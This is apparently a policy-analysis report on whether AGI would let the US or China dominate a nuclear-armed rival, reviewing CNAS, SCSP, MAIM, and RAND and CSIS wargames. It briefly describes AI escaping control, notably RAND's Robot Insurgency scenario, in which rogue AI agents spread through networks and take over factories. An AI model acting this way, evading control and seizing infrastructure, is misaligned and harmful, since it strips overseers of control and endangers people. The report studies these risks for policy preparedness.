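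Agreements could protect some of the most important systems. Acton suggests banning anti-satellite weapon tests above a certain altitude, because the most important early-warning and communication satellites orbit far from Earth. He also proposes a norm against cyber interference with command systems, but expects both measures to be very hard to define and put into practice.

The simplest step he recommends is to teach civilian and military leaders how easily they could misread an incidental attack. Suppose Chinese leaders enter a war believing there is a 5 percent chance that the United States means to disarm them, and then lose a nuclear launcher. If they think such a loss would be 95 percent likely in a disarming campaign but only 5 percent likely in a conventional one, they should raise their estimate to 50 percent. If they instead know that their nuclear and conventional forces are mixed,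 and that a conventional campaign would have a 60 percent chance of hitting a nuclear launcher by accident, they should raise it to only about 8 percent.

Such training would help most in countries whose leaders do not take the danger seriously. Three Russian specialists write in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including Russia's, underestimate it because they assume any escalation would be deliberate. A leader who believes this is more likely to mistake an accidental hit on a nuclear launcher for an intentional one.

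## Do CNAS and the Special Competitive Studies Project expect AGI to bring dominance?

Jacob Stokes of CNAS does not think that building AGI first would by itself let the United States or China dominate the other. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) told the incoming Trump administration in January 2025 that the right AGI programme could secure American dominance for a century. They differ partly because SCSP mostly used "dominance" to mean technological and economic leadership, while Stokes writes about power between states.

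### Turning AGI into power

Stokes is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. He co-wrote *Averting AI Armageddon* and has written about how China makes decisions on nuclear weapons. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he asks readers to suppose that AGI exists or is about to, then works out what would follow for the United States and China. He does not try to predict whether or when AGI will arrive. He calls his method "informed speculation", based on the history of US-China rivalry and on international relations more broadly.

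A reader who thinks AGI is decades away can still use this kind of analysis. But Stokes defines AGI as human-level AI, so someone who expects it to become superintelligent within a year or two could accept his conclusions and still expect dominance soon after.

Stokes's central claim is that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either country. Its owner would have to apply it, and it would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He writes that the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

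Suppose an American AGI could run a $100 billion swarm of underwater drones that finds Chinese missile submarines in the open Pacific. If China could respond by keeping its submarines in defended coastal waters for $5 billion, the swarm would be a poor investment even if it worked as designed.

The word "automatically" makes Stokes's claim easy to defend. Even people who expect AGI to be decisive usually assume that its owner would have to build something with it. They disagree with him about how often such efforts would succeed and whether the owner could finish before its rival caught up. Mitre similarly told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it.

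### Five ways to gain or lose power

Stokes describes five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. The first three resemble the claims that Mueller collected from AGI's advocates. The last two are mostly ways AGI could harm a country that succeeds in developing it.

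An AGI that escaped control might do its first damage in the country that built it, where it would have the most access. It might also harm both that country and its rival, leaving neither ahead. AGI's political effects could weaken its owner too. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and keep cohesion from breaking down at home and abroad. A government dealing with mass unemployment would have less money and attention for a missile shield.

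New military capabilities are the mechanism most directly relevant to nuclear deterrence. Stokes describes limits on this mechanism and the others to "inject some realism into a debate that often veers into the fantastical".

His two tests are whether AGI can do a task and whether it can do it at a reasonable cost. Both are much harder to pass for a disarming strike than for most military work, because the strike has to be nearly perfect. AGI could therefore give the United States a large military advantage over China without giving it dominance.

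The cost test also works differently for nuclear forces. A country will usually abandon a weapon if its rival can cancel the benefit cheaply. But a government that believed a disarming strike would end its rival's threat forever might pay almost anything for it, so poor value alone would not rule out an attempt. The rival might be just as willing to spend, because its survival would be at stake.

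### How long would one country be ahead?

Stokes also divides the future into four phases. Both countries are pursuing AGI in the first, one is on the cusp of it in the second, only one has it in the third, and both have it in the fourth.

A first-mover advantage would have to come mainly from the period when only one country has AGI. American models currently lead Chinese ones by months. If that lead were six months when AGI arrived, and the United States needed two years to build the satellites, missiles and interceptors for a disarming strike, China would have its own AGI for the last 18 months of the programme, or for the last four and a half years if the work took five. Pimpale's scenario allows two to five years for such a programme, but assumes a much larger lead.

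A six-month lead could matter more than this suggests if AGI greatly speeds up research. If research became four times faster, a country six months behind would be missing what used to be two years of progress. It would stay that far behind even after it built its own AGI, as long as the leader kept the same pace. The leader's factories and missile tests would probably speed up less than its research, so the gap in deployed weapons would grow more slowly than the gap in designs.

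Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment, or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. An AI might pass every programming test this year and still be unable to manage a factory two years later. American and Chinese officials could then disagree among themselves about whether the other country had AGI.

He therefore wants Washington to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to count, but they can be misleading. A laboratory with a method that needs a tenth of the computing power could reach AGI in a data centre that looks ordinary in satellite images. Performance tests avoid this problem, but only for models that China releases.

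He is also uncertain about China's intentions. He interprets its policy through four lenses and finds a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If China mainly wants useful AI for factories and government offices, an American sprint to AGI might persuade it to enter the race fully.

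### Preparing to stop China or steal from it

Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but several of his recommendations imply that it would be dangerous for the United States to come second. He wants the United States to keep its technology and resources from helping China's AI development, and to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

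These recommendations are consistent with his main argument, because a country can lose a great deal without being dominated. If AGI helped China win a war over Taiwan or take over much of the world's advanced manufacturing, the United States would be much worse off even with its nuclear deterrent intact.

Theft might be the cheapest way to limit the damage. Stokes argues that China's own alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify it legally and normatively, but he notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets. A country that copied a finished model would skip the research but would still need enough chips to run it on a useful scale.

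If the United States could steal an AGI from China, China could probably steal one from the United States. The risk of theft makes either country less likely to remain the only owner for long. It also gives the first owner a reason to act quickly, before its secrets leak.

Much of the press coverage focused on bombing, which Stokes did discuss. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions." But Wilkins is wrong to write that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, since Stokes only stipulates this for the sake of argument.

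Stokes distinguishes these options by how China might respond. He thinks cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him calling another option, which appears from the context to be military strikes, the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war.

At an event in September 2026, Stokes said American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. They would also have to decide which buildings to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking Chinese data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear-armed powers.

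The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) said the proposal used a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure. An angry article is weak evidence of what China's government would do, but it shows that an American contingency plan can look like a threat in China well before anyone decides to carry it out.

Stokes's argument weakens the case for bombing. A president might risk a great deal to prevent domination if it were certain. But if AGI brings power only after years of difficult work that may fail, the United States would have time to catch up, steal the technology or build defences, all of which are less likely to start a nuclear war. An exercise is still worth holding, because it costs little and might show officials that they could not find the right data centres or would not know when to attack them.

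### Drexel's comparison with nuclear weapons

CNAS had published a more dramatic account, Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, in April 2025. Drexel opens by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which he says revolutionised twentieth-century geopolitics. He adds that world leaders increasingly suggest the impact of AI "may prove even more profound". Drexel is reporting what leaders think, although he clearly takes the idea seriously.

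The comparison with nuclear weapons concerns how much AI might change the world, and it does not imply that one country would dominate. Nuclear weapons changed international politics enormously, largely by making it too dangerous for the strongest countries to try to conquer each other. If AI had an equally large effect, it might strengthen one rival or leave both in more danger.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a useful precedent. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, so the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind. Stalin still tightened his control of eastern Europe, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly gave the United States less leverage than it might seem, because it had only about 50 bombs that summer, would have needed bombers to deliver them, and had leaders who were unwilling to start another world war. A country that developed AGI first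 today would face a rival that already had hundreds of nuclear weapons.

Those who expect AGI to bring dominance could answer that an AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might improve itself and invent other weapons. This is a reason to expect an AGI monopoly to grow faster than the nuclear one did, but the owner would still have to turn the AGI's inventions into working forces before the monopoly ended.

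Drexel focuses more on what the rivalry could do to the world than on who would win a war. In its announcement of the report, CNAS (2025) says he covers four areas beyond the usual military and economic competition: the norms of conflict, the power of the state, emerging bioethics and catastrophic risks. AI could transform all of these without giving either country dominance. For example, if both governments used AI to watch their citizens more closely, both states would become more powerful at home without changing the balance between them.

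Drexel and Stokes therefore disagree less than their tones suggest. Stokes's argument that an important technology does not turn into power by itself is consistent with Drexel's argument that this technology is important enough to change how people live and how countries fight.

Other CNAS authors have different starting points. A CNAS commentary in The Dispatch (2025) addresses a debate that ranges from an AGI Manhattan Project to military preemption. It recommends humility, "because no one knows whether AGI is possible" or what it would do to humanity. Withers studied cyber operations that do not depend on AGI, and Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, examined the national-security risks of China's advanced AI.

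CNAS takes no institutional positions, so anyone who cites it for the claim that AI will outdo nuclear weapons, or for the claim that AGI will not bring dominance, is citing one person's view. Drexel and Stokes wrote about different things, so the change in tone between Drexel's report and Stokes's, 16 months later, doesn't show that the organisation grew more sceptical.

### SCSP's plan to win

SCSP was speaking for itself when it promised dominance in its six-page memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*.

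SCSP used "AGI" for a wide range of systems. It followed a scale from Google DeepMind researchers, whose levels of AGI run from roughly the ability of an unskilled person to better than everyone. The chatbots of early 2025 were already at the lowest level. SCSP expected the next level to arrive that year and wrote that "virtuoso" levels, which the scale defines as performing at least as well as 99 percent of skilled adults, were still to come. A country could therefore lead in "AGI" in SCSP's sense without having anything like a wonder weapon.

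SCSP compared American and Chinese technology, ambitions and infrastructure to judge which country was ahead. It gave the United States the advantage in leading models, chips and private investment, which in 2023 was almost nine times China's. China generated more electricity, about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 against 4,439 in the United States, and had more than three million 5G base stations. SCSP also thought China was better organised to pursue AGI. It named two Beijing research institutes as national programmes openly aiming for AGI, and complained that the United States had none.

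These figures help show which country might build AGI first or run more copies of it, but not how many Chinese missiles would survive an American attack. SCSP was also confident about China's aims, whereas Stokes later judged China's approach to be mixed and unsettled, though Chinese policy may have changed between January 2025 and August 2026.

SCSP proposed several simultaneous government "moonshots", which it compared to the Manhattan Project. It argued that the country could afford more than one because AGI depends on more than hardware. The most specific was a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a world-class computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Building on a base would speed up permits and give officials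 ready access to AGI designed for "national advantage".

A steering committee would get the projects started within six months. SCSP modelled it on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists helped to create radar and the atomic bomb. A small team of strategists would report to the vice president's office on related technologies such as energy and computing. SCSP also suggested new funds for the projects and a national infrastructure bank that would attract private capital with loans, guarantees and investments.

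SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States. Its examples were platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and propaganda aimed at Americans. It thought the country had organised too late for cyber warfare and should not repeat the mistake with AGI. For defence, it recommended export controls, better protection of AI models from theft, and international cooperation on AGI security.

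By taking these steps, SCSP concluded, the United States could "secure dominance for the next century."

The rest of the memo suggests that this mainly meant dominance of the technology. SCSP described AGI as the next general-purpose technology to drive economies, after machinery, electricity and digital computing, and said the United States had led those earlier ages. The memo ended by promising that America would stay at the head of the "global technological frontier".

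On that reading, the promise is much more plausible, but SCSP's own precedents show that it implies little military dominance. The United States led the digital age and gained enormous wealth and superb conventional forces from it. Throughout that period, the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could destroy American cities, and China became able to as well.

The argument does not consider China's nuclear weapons. SCSP mentioned the atomic bomb only as a past American achievement. Its list of weapons whose spread the government already tries to prevent included chemical, biological and radiological weapons but not nuclear ones.

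This omission matters most for the attack options. A Chinese propaganda system would probably run in data centres in China. A cyberattack might disrupt it for a week, but destroying it could mean bombing the Chinese mainland. Chinese leaders might respond by sabotaging American power stations, attacking bases in Japan or putting their nuclear forces on alert. SCSP did not consider which of these they would choose, or whether stopping the propaganda would be worth the risk. A biological attack in progress might justify a much larger risk, so a useful plan would have to treat the two cases differently.

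Because the memo is short and its readers could get nuclear advice from the Pentagon, it could reasonably leave out detailed war plans. But it also proposes attacks on a nuclear power's AI without mentioning that the country has nuclear weapons, and that omission is harder to excuse.

Ylli Bajraktari, who leads SCSP, told AI Today (2025) that the United States was in a generational competition with China and that "if we lose here, we will lose on everything." This claim overlooks nuclear deterrence, which would still protect the United States' survival if China built AGI first, unless AGI also enabled China to defeat American nuclear forces.

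### Can Schmidt's two positions fit together?

Two months after the memo, SCSP's founder, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warned, by contrast, that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

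They called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If the United States seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate China, China could hack the project, damage its equipment or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The United States could do the same to China, and because both would know this, neither would try to dominate the other this way.

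The paper also argued against an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, because China would not passively let the United States gain a permanent advantage. SCSP had just recommended several AGI projects modeled on the Manhattan Project.

The two documents agree on much. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to compete by using AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. SCSP's proposals for export controls, security and infrastructure fit easily into that programme. Its attack options resemble the sabotage that MAIM depends on, although SCSP intended them for AI that a rival had already weaponised, and under MAIM states would act before a rival succeeded.

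SCSP also saw that others might sabotage American AGI projects, since it asked for cybersecurity standards to protect them. It treated sabotage as a security problem to solve, whereas in MAIM a rival's ability to sabotage the project keeps the peace. If American security became good enough to stop China from interfering by hacking, China would have to choose between accepting American superintelligence and bombing the data centres.

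The positions would be compatible if SCSP used "dominance" to mean leadership in ordinary economic competition. Schmidt could then consistently support the United States building the best models, selling them around the world and using them in its armed forces, while stopping short of anything that would let it disarm China. SCSP's memo names no individual author, so the wording may not be his.

Chinese officials would have to believe in that limit, and SCSP's plan would give them little reason to. They would see a general running a secret computing cluster on an American military base, under a programme whose stated objective was to "Ensure U.S. domination". They could not tell from outside whether the cluster was designing vaccines or searching for their submarines, because the same computers could do both.

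The plan would be more compatible with MAIM if it dropped the language of domination, let inspectors verify some of what the cluster does, and promised not to use the cluster against China's nuclear forces. Each of these changes has drawbacks. Inspectors might learn secrets, and a promise about how the United States will use an AI is hard to check once the AI exists.

SCSP would also have to choose a different site for its cluster, which it wanted near Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that a rival could attack one without killing many civilians and starting a wider war.

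## What happened when experts played out AGI and AI crises?

Stokes wants American officials to hold an exercise on how they might stop China from developing AGI. RAND already runs exercises on similar crises. In its "Day After AGI" series, players usually act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on major security decisions. They have to recommend a response to an alarming event that has just happened.

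The exercise format is much older than the worry about AGI. RAND researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to information warfare in 1995. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a future conflict between Iran and the United States, which the researchers ran six times in five months.

The AGI version lasts two hours and requires no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of 10 to 16 people, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the players debate what to do. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they debate again. RAND analysts later review the notes for the judgements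 behind the players' decisions and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

By late 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises across nine scenarios, according to its researcher Rich Girven. They took more than 1,400 player-hours, with about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

Most of the crises are not about one country disarming another. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*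 (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar RAND sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

### China's moonshot and an American company's claim

The Two Moonshots scenario addresses AGI dominance most directly. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs, which would mean 60 to 96 players at RAND's usual group size. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

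The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. China's deadline might be unrealistic, and a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate. Many players recommended more investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and some saw a case for giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. Players also wanted the government to understand advanced AI better, at home and abroad, and to agree in advance on how it would work with the companies building it.

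Players disagreed about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI in ways that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

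An aggressive response could include obstructing Chinese research or heavily funding American laboratories, as well as an attack. But these players were willing to take larger risks because of a judgement that nobody in the room could check. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, which suggests they did not think the government could do this yet.

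The belief and the aggressive recommendations occurred together in the exercise, but that does not show that one caused the other. A player who already saw China as an implacable enemy might be more inclined both to fear a Chinese AGI and to favour a tough response. To test whether the belief caused the recommendations, RAND would have to give randomly chosen groups different information about what AGI could do.

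The report's main findings do not mention nuclear retaliation. The closest is a concern for "strategic and crisis stability" between the United States and China. Specialists use "strategic stability" mainly to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, so some players may well have had retaliation in mind. If so, it did not stand out as a reason to doubt the first-mover advantage.

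### A cyberattack with no known author

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and do not communicate.

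RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 people in total. Seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who attend such meetings, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied greatly between groups. Everyone in one group had government experience, while another had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

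Players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the crisis. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so if it guessed wrong, it might threaten the country whose cooperation it most needed.

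Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. They identified some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military command networks.

For future crises, the participants mostly wanted practical capabilities, such as tracing an AI-enabled attack quickly, shutting down particular systems without shutting down everything, and restoring essential services from backups. They also asked for a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI and for ways to deter other countries from exploiting a crisis. Some of their ideas for fighting the AI were drastic, including electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics with a burst of energy.

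Smith and colleagues record no discussion of nuclear retaliation. They mention electromagnetic pulse weapons, some of which use a nuclear explosion, but do not say which kind the players meant. Their report is short and organised around the players' main concerns, so it may have left out a passing remark about China's nuclear forces. Still, players in every run considered whether China was responsible, and they discussed mobilising against it near Taiwan, so it is striking that China's nuclear weapons are not one of the report's seven key issues.

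### Facing a rival whose AI is a mystery

In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran two exercises centred on nuclear weapons. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias tested whether people manage a crisis differently when they do not know how good a rival's AI is. They studied AI that helps armed forces and governments analyse information and make decisions, and that is much less capable than AGI.

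The 29 players each had at least ten years of national-security experience and made decisions for a fictional country called Green. Green's ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information about everything except Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate that described the AI and put the two countries roughly level. The other knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it to make decisions. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference between the groups would probably be due to the briefing rather than to the players' existing views.

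The players did not know that Purple would escalate no matter what they did. In the first round they faced a diplomatic crisis, and each chose three responses from a list of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing four of Green's military advisers and as many as 20 of Orange's personnel.

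In the last round, Purple launched a much larger conventional attack on both countries. It hit Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, bomber airfields and submarine ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green hit back. Acton worries about this kind of entanglement between conventional and nuclear forces.

| Decision | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
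|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the first response, from 1 to 6 | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No, for overall strength |
| Preferred military target | Systems that support decisions | Weapons | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Response to the large attack | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

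The only statistically significant difference came after the large attack, when players who did not understand Purple's AI retaliated harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They hoped a strong blow would make up for what they did not know and keep the war from escalating, an approach they called "escalating to de-escalate".

Players who knew more about Purple's AI thought about how it would interpret their actions. They tried to send signals to Purple's software as well as its leaders, and discussed confusing the programs that advised those leaders. They were wary of bombing Purple's data centres, because these often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. In the other group, some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information and giving worse advice.

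Neither group used nuclear weapons, even after Purple had struck forces that Green would need for nuclear war. That fits Kroenig and Massa's argument that a government in this position has many choices besides firing nuclear weapons. But Green had lost only 10 percent of its air and naval forces, and its players knew it could still retaliate. They might have chosen differently if they had believed one more day of bombing would disarm them.

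### What 29 players can tell us

CSIS found no significant effect on most of the players' choices, but 29 players are too few to rule one out. If ignorance of a rival's AI doubled the share of players who favoured a military strike, from 30 to 60 percent, an experiment with about 15 players in each group would miss that difference more often than not. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so their choices were not fully independent, which further weakens the evidence.

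The one statistically significant result could be due to chance. CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures: the kinds of response they chose, the strength of those responses, their targets, their estimates of nuclear risk in two rounds, and their final military action. If the briefings had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The study's tests overlapped, so the true figure would be somewhat different.

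Jensen and his co-authors at CSIS draw some conclusions that are too strong for this evidence. They write that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and tell the national-security community to "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. They are more careful at the end, where they ask for more players, more participants from outside the United States and comparisons with the general public. They also warn that experts "tend to get things wrong and may not see change".

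They recommend that intelligence agencies learn how rivals use AI in decision-making, and that American and Chinese officials discuss automated warfare before a crisis over Taiwan. Both recommendations would be sensible even if the difference in the last round were due to chance.

The experiment provides very little evidence about AGI dominance, because CSIS gave both countries a secure ability to retaliate and did not put either one ahead in AI. No player had to decide whether to disarm Purple while Green had the chance, or what to do if Purple's AI was about to make Green's submarines visible. CSIS suggests that future games include a rival with more AI capability, which would come much closer to testing dominance.

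### What CSIS studies instead

CSIS does not appear to have published a study of whether AGI would let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Its work on AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about how AI could affect the systems and people that control those weapons, and how it could make a crisis harder to manage.

The collection by Ahmed and colleagues contains 20 papers published by CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues. Fishberg's paper is about when armed forces could trust AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). He argues that good average performance is not enough, because even a minor error could be catastrophic. An AI that correctly interprets 99.99 percent of sensor readings would still make about one mistake a year if it checked 10,000 readings a year. Fishberg therefore wants proof of how a system will behave in the worst case, and a taboo against using AI that nobody can verify.

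Philipp Rombach's paper in the same volume examines how fiction and historical analogies shape ideas about AI in NC3, and Ariel Phuphaphantakarn's examines the psychology of relying on algorithms for deterrence. Other papers address survivability but not AGI. Sam Lair writes about how a new American missile interceptor could affect a crisis, and Colin Levaunt about whether non-nuclear strategic weapons make a first strike more tempting. Anyone assessing AGI dominance would also need to answer these questions, because a disarming strike would probably depend on both interceptors and non-nuclear strategic weapons.

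Doreen Horschig, who edited the collection, warns in her introduction that AI and other new technologies leave leaders less time to decide and blur the line between conventional and nuclear operations. She worries about miscalculation, which could cause a nuclear war even if neither side had a prospect of winning.

CSIS has also run an exercise, described in *Red Kraken*, in which an AI agent played China against an American side. The agent first disrupted the contractors that supply American forces. It then attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, so that they would make decisions with corrupted data. Such an attack could slow an American deployment, but it would not affect a submarine's missiles.

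### Why a game cannot test a weapon

A scenario's writers decide what its technology can do. If they tell players that an American AGI has located every Chinese submarine, the players may produce a detailed plan to sink them all, but that plan isn't evidence that an AGI could find any of them. RAND tells its players to assume that the world's vulnerabilities are about the same as today's unless told otherwise. In Robot Insurgency, the researchers deliberately emphasised an AI escaping control because the danger could be very large, though they admitted that it was unclear how this might happen.

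Games are better at showing how the parts of a decision depend on each other. Smith and colleagues recommend them for problems in which researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related. In two hours of argument, players can discover that a plan for confronting China would ruin a plan for working with it, and that officials must be able to trace an attack before they can decide. Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

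Players' first reactions are weaker evidence of what a government would do. Players in a RAND exercise don't risk losing a city or an election. They choose among options the organisers prepared and advise an imaginary president, while a real president could reject everything they recommend. RAND's two scenarios about China and rogue AI and the CSIS experiment had no team of people playing the other side, so they can't show whether an aggressive American move would make China back down.

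RAND looked for players whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it, and took recommendations from its own AI experts, so the players may take AGI more seriously than most of the officials who would respond to a real crisis. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, which helped sharpen the discussion but makes the four groups harder to compare.

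AI players would make it easy to run the same crisis thousands of times, but it is not clear what researchers could learn about human leaders from the AI players' choices. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They conclude that nobody knows where AI escalation comes from. Until researchers find out, they might learn more about the AI models than about the crisis from a thousand games that end in nuclear war.

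RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly, to see which capabilities help. It could also repeat Two Moonshots, randomly assigning groups to different conditions as CSIS did. Half the groups would receive an intelligence estimate that China could still destroy American cities after any AGI-enabled attack, and the other half would not. If 60 percent of the groups without the estimate recommended aggressive action, compared with 30 percent of the groups with it, RAND would need about 42 groups of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is 84 two-hour exercises, which is feasible for an organisation that has already run hundreds.

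## What if leaders only believe that a rival is close to a decisive weapon?

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the players' advice depended on what they believed about a first-mover advantage. Karl Mueller thinks real governments could behave the same way. In his September 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about how fast AGI is approaching, and what reaching it would mean, than on the reality of either. Even if Fearon is right that AGI could not make a disarming strike reliable, Chinese leaders might attack because they feared such a strike.

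### From fear to attack

Mueller writes that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. He thinks writers on AI often focus on the motive and neglect the decision to act on it.

The motive could begin when leaders expect to lose their deterrent. Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that within two years an American AI will be able to find all of China's submarines and mobile launchers. The report may be wrong, and China's missiles still work, but leaders who believe it expect to lose their protection against American threats.

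They would then believe that they could threaten to retaliate for only two more years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the volume, warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The shorter the period seems, the less time leaders have to check the report, negotiate or build more submarines.

The belief alone could tempt leaders to launch a preventive attack, before the rival becomes more dangerous. Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models and the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941, as an example of what strategic desperation can lead to.

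Deterrence could still hold, because the United States would already have its nuclear weapons if a rival attacked, whatever its AI might do later. Crippling the huge American AI industry would take more than a few small strikes, and nobody could bomb it anonymously.

Suppose Chinese leaders think an attack carries a 20 percent risk of nuclear war, and that nuclear war would be twice as bad as American domination. If the attack were certain to stop the American project, it would look worthwhile to them once they put the chance of domination without an attack above 40 percent. If it had only a 50 percent chance of success, they would have to put the chance of domination above 80 percent.

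Mueller adds that states are often hostile to each other but have rarely gone to war, especially in the past 80 years, and that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. China may also not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy their work, and try to use it better. Its leaders might doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

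China's beliefs may differ from America's. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that more of China's influential figures seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt makes an early attack less likely, but it could disappear quickly after a dramatic American success.

Deterrence is weakest against small attacks that the attacker can deny. A hacker who corrupts one training run might delay a project by a month without leaving proof. Mueller expects such attacks to achieve less than large ones. But a victim that discovered several might retaliate and start the larger war both sides had avoided.

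### When prevention looks worthwhile

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined when leaders would choose a preventive attack. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, they consider four things:

- how large, fast and lasting a shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

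The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect both to arrive quickly and last. If armed forces and companies adopt AGI slowly, a government that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up.

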